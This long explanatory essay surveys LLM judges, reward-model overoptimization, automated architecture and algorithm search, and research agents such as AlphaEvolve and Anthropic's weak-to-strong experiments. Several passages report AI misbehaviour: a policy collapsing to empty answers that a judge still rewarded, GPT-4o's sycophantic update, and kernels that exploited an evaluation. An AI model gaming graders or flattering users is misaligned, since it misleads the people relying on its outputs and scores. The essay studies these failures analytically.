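The best-documented bias is a preference for long answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. The copy added no information, but Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

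In AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, prompted the baseline model to be either concise or detailed and had the results judged against its ordinary answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 64.3%, so a team could have gained 14 points over an even score of 50% by adding one sentence to the prompt.

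Their correction fits an equation to the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(model + length + difficulty)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term represents the model's quality, the second the difference in length between the two answers, and the third the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

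The length correction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one small model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on whether it was asked for shorter or longer answers. The correction also addresses only length bias. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

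### Empty answers that pass

A judge can be fooled even when it is given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed this when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The answers from the model being trained had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, with phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and nothing after them, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

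The researchers then gave ten such empty replies to several judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, o1 0.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7%. The stronger judges made this mistake much less often, but o1 still accepted "Thought process:" in 10.8% of cases on another question set. Even if a judge rarely accepts an empty reply, reinforcement learning can make that reply the trained model's usual answer, because it reinforces whatever earns a reward.

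Taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably reduce false passes, but they almost disappeared after the researchers added 20,000 worthless opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples.

### What still sways the judges of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same bias tests on two older judges, five language models from 2026 and eight typed decision models. They changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and measured the share of verdicts that changed. From this they subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

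The 2026 language models have almost no position bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs of very similar answers. In the new tests, swapping the answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts beyond chance, and at most 6% for any of the 2026 language models. All eight typed decision models still had the bias. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes it, but takes twice as many queries.

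Length bias has partly reversed, and all five 2026 language models now penalise padding, even when the padded answer is better. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone also still sways them. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on factual questions fell from 94% to 77% in tests that padded the answers or changed their tone. Tone swayed the typed decision models too, and a typical one's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was rewritten emotionally.

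Some of these reactions may be reasonable. An older model wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear. The judges also marked down answers with invented citations, as a careful human might.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own 25% more, but the judges also favoured some other models, so the result was inconclusive. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text tended to score their own answers higher. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), other researchers have found a similar preference for models from the judge's own family. A judge may favour its family's answers because they really are better, and one way to find out is to test it on questions with checkable answers. A team that compares its own new model with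 a rival's should at least try a judge from a third company.

### Correcting a judge's score

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The pass rate it reports is:

reported rate = true rate × pass rate for good answers + (1 − true rate) × pass rate for bad answers

If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a system whose answers are good 60% of the time gets a reported rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, which is two points too high. A wordier system might be good only 55% of the time but give bad answers that look more convincing, so the judge passes 35% of them. Its reported rate would be 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 65%. The worse system scores three points higher, and a larger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong result.

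Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. People mark a small sample of the answers, which shows how often the judge passes good and bad ones. The team then solves the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − pass rate for bad answers) ÷ (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)

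| | Concise system | Wordy system |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 55% |
| Judge's reported rate | 62% | 65.3% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 60% | 55% |
| Corrected with the concise system's error rates | 60% | 64.6% |

The last row shows the shortcut of measuring the judge's errors on one system and reusing them for the next. Here it widens the false lead from 3.3 points to 4.6, because the correction divides the lead by 0.7, the gap between the judge's two pass rates.

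The same thing happens with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones, which would have shown up in the labelled sample in advance. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for every system and reporting them with confidence intervals.

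If people have to mark a sample anyway, a team could use their marks alone and drop the judge. Lee and colleagues show when the judge is worth keeping. If it is equally accurate on good and bad answers and has judged enough of them, correcting its scores beats using the human marks alone only when it is right more than about 85% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps when the true rate of good answers is between 17% and 83%. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was worth keeping by this standard, although the stronger ones came closer.

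A third method combines the two, and Fiedler found it the most dependable. It starts from the human marks and uses the judge to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + w × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people pass 57% of a sample from the wordy system, and the judge passes 68% of that sample but only 65% of all the system's answers. The sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of good answers than the full set. The weight w depends on how well the judge tracks the human marks and is about 0.6 here, so the estimated human pass rate for all the answers is 57 + 0.6 × (65 − 68), or 55.2%.

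In the example, with 200 human marks per system, the standard error of the gap between the systems is about 6.1 points with the 1978 correction, 4.9 with human marks alone and 3.8 with the combination. That is enough to show that the judge's verdict can't be trusted, but not that the concise system is five points better. Detecting a five-point gap 80% of the time would take about 2,300 marks per system with the correction, 1,500 with human marks alone and 900 with the combination.

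A team can practically use human marks to correct a language model's verdicts in a final comparison, but not for each of 700 changes in a search. For most of a search, the team has to rely on uncorrected verdicts, and it should collect new human marks whenever the style of the answers changes.

### Optimising against a judge

Searching or training for a high score from a judge will change the style of the answers, because it favours whatever the judge rewards. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates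 n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself to score higher.

The proxy score kept rising, while the true reward, the score from the large reward model, rose, peaked and then fell. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard statistical measure called KL divergence. With d as its square root, the true reward R follows:

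best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how much optimising helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws take over. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α ÷ 2β, and the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
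|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking the judge's favourite from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking it from ten. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave a higher true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point helped no more than stopping earlier would have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward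 optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 study as its closest forerunner.

The experiments used a model in place of human judges, and the models were small by current standards, so a team can't use the formulas to predict when the quality of its own system will peak. It can find the peak by having people rate a sample of answers at regular intervals during the optimisation. If the judge's score is still rising but the human ratings have stopped improving, the team should return to the earlier version that people rated highest.

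### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment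 and did not isolate the effect of each change.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. It released the update because users in the trial liked it.

The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both depended partly on whether users clicked the thumbs-up. If agreeable answers earn more approval in training, they will earn more in the trial too. The testers' doubts were the only evidence from a different source. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases because of such doubts, even when the metrics are good.

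### Judging whole papers

Researchers have also used a language model to judge finished research. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities, generates ideas, runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. Lu, Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to measure the system's progress (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, 2026). A language model writes five reviews of a paper under the NeurIPS conference's guidelines, then acts as the chair and decides whether to accept the paper.

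They tested the reviewer on past submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, whose decisions are public. For papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%. This is the average of two shares: the accepted papers that it accepted, and the rejected papers that it rejected. Human reviewers also scored 66% in the NeurIPS experiment of 2021, when two committees judged the same papers. The errors, however, ran in opposite directions:

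| | Accepts a paper the conference rejected | Rejects a paper the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% |

The human pattern of errors is safer for filtering the output of an automatic system. Of 100 papers, 30 of which deserve acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 25 good ones and 36 bad ones, while human reviewers would accept about 14 good ones and 12 bad ones. If fewer of the papers deserve acceptance, as is likely for an AI system's first attempts, the share of bad papers among those accepted grows for both.

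Lu and colleagues found that the reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system used newer language models or more computation. They took this as evidence that the papers improved, but they had validated the reviewer on papers written by people, and *BenGER* found that a judge can be less accurate on text written by models. They also picked three papers from a larger set and submitted them to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop. One scored above the average threshold for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

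Even a reviewer that predicted every decision correctly would only reproduce one committee's judgment, and a second committee would often disagree with it. Acceptance also does not show that a result is true. The AI Scientist's common failures include code that does not correctly implement the idea in the paper, and a reviewer who reads only the paper may be unable to notice this.

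## Letting a search program run the experiments

If a quick, automatic score is enough to automate research, automation should have started long before language models could write code. Machine learning researchers have had such scores for decades, and they built programs that choose an experiment, run it, and use the result to choose the next one. These programs first tuned settings, then designed networks, and later wrote whole algorithms.

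### Tuning settings

In grid search, someone lists a few values for each hyperparameter and a program trains a model with every combination. Each extra hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs. Autoresearch's training file has 14 settings, and trying two values of each would take 16,384 experiments, or 57 days at twelve an hour.

Random search draws every setting at random from a range. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared it with the grid searches from an earlier study of eight image tasks. The grids used about 100 runs per task on average. Random search over seven hyperparameters did as well or better with eight runs.

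Random search works better than grid search because usually only a few hyperparameters matter. Suppose a team has nine runs to tune two hyperparameters, and only the learning rate affects the result. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random draws test nine. Bergstra and Bengio estimated that between one and four of their seven hyperparameters mattered on any one task. The learning rate always did, but the others varied from task to task, so no single grid designed in advance would have suited every task.

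The chance that at least one of T random runs lands in a good region is:

probability = 1 − (1 − v)^T

Here v is the share of the search space that is good. Following a similar calculation in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), suppose the good values fill half the range of each hyperparameter that matters. If two matter, a quarter of the space is good, and 11 runs give a 95% chance of success. If four matter, the same chance takes 47 runs. If all 14 of autoresearch's settings mattered this much, it would take about 49,000 runs.

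Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. After each run, the program fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It picks the setting with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the result would beat the best so far, counting worse results as zero. Suppose the best loss so far is 0.978. The model is almost certain that setting A will reach 0.977, an expected improvement of 0.001. It predicts 0.980 for setting B, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Because B could turn out much better than predicted, its expected improvement is 0.0015, and the program tries B. In 2011, *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* reported that random search and methods of this kind could find better results than people had found by hand.

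People still chose the hyperparameters and their ranges, so none of these methods could try an idea that nobody had listed as a setting. Those choices also affected how many runs a search needed. When Bergstra and Bengio added several ways of preprocessing the data to the search, random search needed 32 runs instead of eight to beat the grids consistently, although with 64 or more it found better models than before. On a harder problem with 32 hyperparameters, random search did worse on two of seven tasks than experts who combined manual tuning with grids.

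### Designing networks

Neural architecture search extends the method from settings to the structure of the network. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the filter height, filter width and number of filters from four options each. It could also choose which earlier layers to connect to that layer.

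A program then built the network and trained it for 50 passes through the data. The reward was the cube of the network's accuracy on 5,000 validation images. Cubing makes differences between good networks count for more, so going from 94% to 95% raises the reward by 2.7 points instead of one. The program adjusted the controller to make the same choices more likely if the reward was above the recent average, and less likely if it was below.

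The controller tried 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, training 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, reports that the search took two weeks, which is about 270,000 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, the price listed in nanochat for a much newer GPU, that would cost about $800,000.

The best network had an error rate of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le lowered to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. A similar hand-designed network had an error rate of 3.74%, and a newer version of it reached 3.46%. To keep the search manageable, they had fixed the positions of two special layers and made the controller design the network in blocks of three layers. Afterward, they tuned the learning rate and other settings with a grid search.

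On a language task, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a network applies to each word in turn. The search space contained about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, and the controller could test 15,000. Its best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best previous design. The controller also beat random search. Melis and colleagues later beat this cell with a well-tuned LSTM, a design from 1997.

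### Sharing weights to cut the cost

Zoph and Le trained every candidate from scratch. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced a method called ENAS that avoids this by building one large network that contains every candidate as a path through it. Candidates that use the same layer share its parameters, so training one partly trains many others, and the program can score a new candidate without training it first. A search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, which by the paper's estimate cut GPU time by a factor of more than 1,000.

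DARTS, another method from 2018, dropped the controller. At each point in the network, it runs all the options at once and mixes their outputs. It learns the mixing weights by gradient descent, the same kind of small adjustments that train the parameters. At the end, it keeps the option with the largest weight at each point.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, checked how much of the success came from the search methods. The DARTS paper had compared its method with a random search that fully trained eight designs on the language task. Li and Talwalkar combined random search with a form of successive halving, which stops weak runs early, and tried more than 300 designs in the same two GPU-days. They also tested random search with shared weights:

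| Method | Perplexity, language task | Error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as reported in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

The stronger baselines closed most of the gap. DARTS kept a small lead on images, and random search with shared weights had the best score on language. However, a second run of that random search with new seeds scored a worse 56.5, so the language result does not show which method is better. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on architecture search from leading conferences, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

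In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared leading search methods with picking designs at random and found that, on average, the methods did no better. They attributed this partly to weight sharing, which distorted the ranking of candidate designs so much that it no longer reflected their true performance.

Other tests found that shared weights are a poor proxy for full training. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the design that ranked first using shared weights was typically only 15th to 19th best in a small search space. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) estimated that in one of its search spaces, a search guided by shared weights had a 61% chance of beating a random search given the same amount of time, where 50% would mean no advantage.

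### Why a narrow search space flatters every method

Random search did well partly because people had already removed most of the bad designs. Many of these searches design only a small cell, which a hand-designed template repeats to make the full network. A sample of 300 random designs has a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 1%. If those designs differ from the very best by less than the noise between seeds, no search method can show an advantage.

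Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, found that accuracy in a widely used search space of cells varied so little between designs that changing the random seed could change their ranking. The hand-designed template mattered more than the operations the search chose, and many search methods struggled to beat the average random design. A paper that reports only the final accuracy can therefore credit the search with gains that come from the template or the training recipe.

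In larger and more varied spaces, a good search method can still help. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) compared weight sharing with random search on progressively harder spaces and found realistic tasks where weight sharing gave substantial gains. Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting how much more compute random search would need to reach the same result. A team can use this figure to tell whether its good results come from the search method or from an easy search space.

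A narrow space also limits what a search can discover. Zoph and Le's language search could produce only recurrent cells. The Transformer, which people designed and published in 2017, has no recurrent cell, so that search could not have found it with any amount of compute.

### Evolving whole algorithms

In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to remove most of the human design from the search space. Their system, AutoML-Zero, started from empty programs and built learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. It kept a population of programs, copied a good one, changed the copy at random, scored it on small image tasks and discarded the oldest program. Good programs were so rare in this space that random search did far worse.

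The evolved programs included a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust each parameter. Later programs used other known techniques, such as averaging a model's weights during training. AutoML-Zero showed that a search program guided by a score could rediscover textbook methods developed over decades, but it did not produce a method that researchers went on to use. People also had to untangle the evolved code to see what it did.

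Google researchers applied a similar approach to optimizers in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). This time the search started from AdamW, the standard optimizer, which was already known to work well. The search scored candidates on small, quick tasks, and the researchers then tested the best ones on larger tasks, because many did well only at small scale.

The winning program was cluttered. Software removed the redundant lines, and the researchers then simplified the rest by hand. They deleted an arcsine and a clipping step after finding that the results were no worse without them. They noticed that three other lines together did nothing more than take the sign of a number, and that the program did not need to store one of its two running averages. The result, Lion, fits in one line:

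parameter change = −learning rate × sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the parameter, and m is a running average of past gradients. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves up or down by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one average instead of two.

Lion raised one image model's accuracy by up to two points and cut the computation for pretraining on a large image collection by up to five times. On language models, it performed similarly to or slightly better than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Lion did not become the standard for language models, though, and runs in the NanoGPT speedrun came to use Muon, an optimizer designed by people.

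### Language models as the source of changes

AutoML-Zero and the search that found Lion changed programs at random, so most changes were useless. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, had a language model rewrite a function instead. One of its programs constructed a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest such set known before had 496 points.

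Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, needed a test that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any language, can spend hours on each test, and needs only thousands of samples. The user supplies a working program with the editable parts marked and a function that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

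1. Pick a program from the database, along with some other good ones for inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores.
3. Have a language model propose edits.
4. Apply the edits and score the new program, using easy tests first and harder ones only if it does well.
5. Add promising programs to the database, which keeps a varied collection so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

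AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 uses. It also improved the training of Gemini, Google's language model. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tiles that made a kernel used in training 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speed-up shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel probably takes up about 5% of training. The work on the kernel took days, while engineers would normally need months.

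The score in this search was hard to cheat. A tile rule changes how the chip divides the work but not the mathematics, so a bad rule can only slow the computation, unlike the kernels that exploited Sakana's evaluation. The team also searched on half of the matrix shapes and tested the result on the other half.

Novikov and colleagues were equally careful with a scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They guided the search with a simulator, tested the best scheduler on recent workloads the search had not used, and then measured its performance across all the machines. The scheduler recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise have sat idle.

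### AlphaEvolve and its successors in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reported that the AlphaEvolve system had become a regular tool for designing Google's TPU chips. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models while improving the model's quality. The report lists only successes, so it does not show how often a search fails.

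Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to all its customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Other teams have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and also did well with open-weight models.

People still do much of the preparation. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, a programmer writes the task instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users likewise supply working code and their own measures of success.

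### Who chose the space and the score

People chose the search space, the score and the budget in all these cases. What differed was how much freedom they left to the program and whether anyone used the result:

| Search | Search space | Score | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's language search | Recurrent cells built from a short list of operations | Validation perplexity | Went into the TensorFlow library, but Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks |
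| AutoML-Zero | Programs made of basic mathematical operations | Accuracy on small image tasks | None, since it rediscovered known methods |
| Lion | Edits to AdamW | Performance on small models, then on larger ones | Google's advertising system and some research |
| AlphaEvolve's tile rule | Rules for dividing up a matrix multiplication | Running time on the chips that train Gemini | Google trains Gemini with it |
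| AlphaEvolve's scheduler | Functions that rank machines for each job | Idle resources in a simulator | Google runs it in all its data centres |

People adopted a result more readily when its score was closer to what they wanted. Google wanted a faster kernel, and the score was the kernel's running time on Google's own chips. Lion was scored on small networks, so it needed many further experiments before anyone could trust it.

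One possible reason the early searches automated so little research is that they had no good source of ideas. AlphaEvolve's results support this. It performed worse with only a small language model, or without background information in its prompts, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. On this view, the scores were already useful, and better models will make better use of them.

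Much of the work also lies in choosing the search space and the score, and a better source of edits does not remove that work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions, because many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw the first results. The two days Google DeepMind reports for its cache search may not include this kind of work.

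## Letting a research agent run the experiments

In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to programs, but a fixed procedure picks which program to change and ranks the results by score. In a research agent, such as the one in autoresearch, the language model makes those decisions too. Autoresearch's agent edits only one file and reads a single number. Later systems gave their agents more freedom and more to read.

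### What an agent can learn from a failed run

When a new training method gets a terrible score, a search program records the score and tries something else, but an agent can read the log to look for the cause. If the loss fell normally for a few hundred steps and then shot up as the gradients exploded, the learning rate was probably too high and the method may be fine, so the agent can lower the rate and run it again. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, use a case like this to argue that an evolutionary search might abandon a whole line of research because of one bad setting.

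An agent can also check an idea's premise before starting a full training run. If a method works only when the model can already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent, a quick test on a few hundred examples will show whether it can. Wen and colleagues at first made their agents follow a fixed sequence from proposal to plan to code to full training, and the agents rushed into full training even when an idea rested on an untested assumption. Without the sequence, the agents ran small experiments first and continued only if the assumption held. These observations come from development runs, and the researchers did not confirm them at full scale.

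Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, measured how much such feedback helps. They gave teams of agents three training programs to improve. Each agent specialised in one aspect, such as the optimizer or the data, and all read a shared record of earlier proposals, scores and failures. No human intervened during the search.

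| Task | Starting score | Best score | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: lowest loss from ten minutes of training | 1.0810 bits per byte | 1.0722 | 900 |
| A 12-layer nanochat model: highest CORE score in a fixed time | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun: shortest time to 96% accuracy | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | 97 |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 improved on the best result so far and 592 ran properly without improving it. The other 560 gave no valid score, because they crashed, ran out of time, produced too large a model or missed the accuracy target. The agents could learn from these failures too, because the record included the reason for each one. In the nanochat task, one agent noticed that the attention code was running on a slow path and moved it to a faster one. Later agents saw in the record that the program now had time to spare and used that time to train on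 more text, which raised the CORE score.

The researchers also compared four set-ups on Parameter Golf, where lower scores are better, with 200 trials each. The specialists scored 1.0731, ten agents without specialities 1.0745 and a single agent 1.0754. Agents that could not see the shared record scored 1.0774 and found three improvements, while the specialists found 16. Each set-up ran only once, so the small gaps between the first three may be due to chance.

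Some of the accepted changes may also have been luck. The 36 that the agents kept in the long Parameter Golf run gained an average of 0.00024 bits per byte each, about a third of the deviation across seeds measured on autoresearch's task. If Parameter Golf is similarly noisy, a single run could not have confirmed most of them. The agents also combined known techniques and did not invent anything as novel as the Transformer.

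### A problem with one score and no known solution

Anthropic's researchers gave agents an open problem in AI safety called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so a small language model, the teacher, stands in for the people. It labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learns from the labels. The aim is to bring the student close to the performance it would reach with correct labels.

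Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The score was:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 79.4% with the teacher's labels. The student has recovered 19.4 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a score of 0.97. A student that reached 64.6% would score 0.23.

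Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the score by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points and by 0.2 if it is five points. The researchers chose two models that had a large gap between them and were small enough for each training run to take less than two hours.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. A remote server held the test labels and returned a score for each submission. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method scored 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

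Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68, almost three times the human result.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. Two people working eight hours a day would have spent 112 hours on the baselines, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the test set was used to choose among submissions. Choosing the best of many submissions inflates the 0.97 by an unknown amount.

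Transfer to other tasks is better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics answers and checking code, changing only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, and the student was much weaker at code than at mathematics.

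The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and uses the student's own judgment to correct the doubtful ones. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list it at 0.78, well below the best. They think it failed because the model's untrained preferences on production data were too weak to correct any labels, and they suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped. A single trial of one method cannot show how often the agents' ideas would work in production.

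The agents did better when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Without one, they soon converged on a few approaches, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. The agents did much worse when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

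### Ten alignment failures and many more scores

A single score on a single dataset lets an agent find tricks that work only there. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, therefore had agents improve several scores at once. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, each with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

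share closed = (new score − untrained score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained score)

The agents worked to raise the geometric mean of the shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If the method makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore cannot make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

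Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

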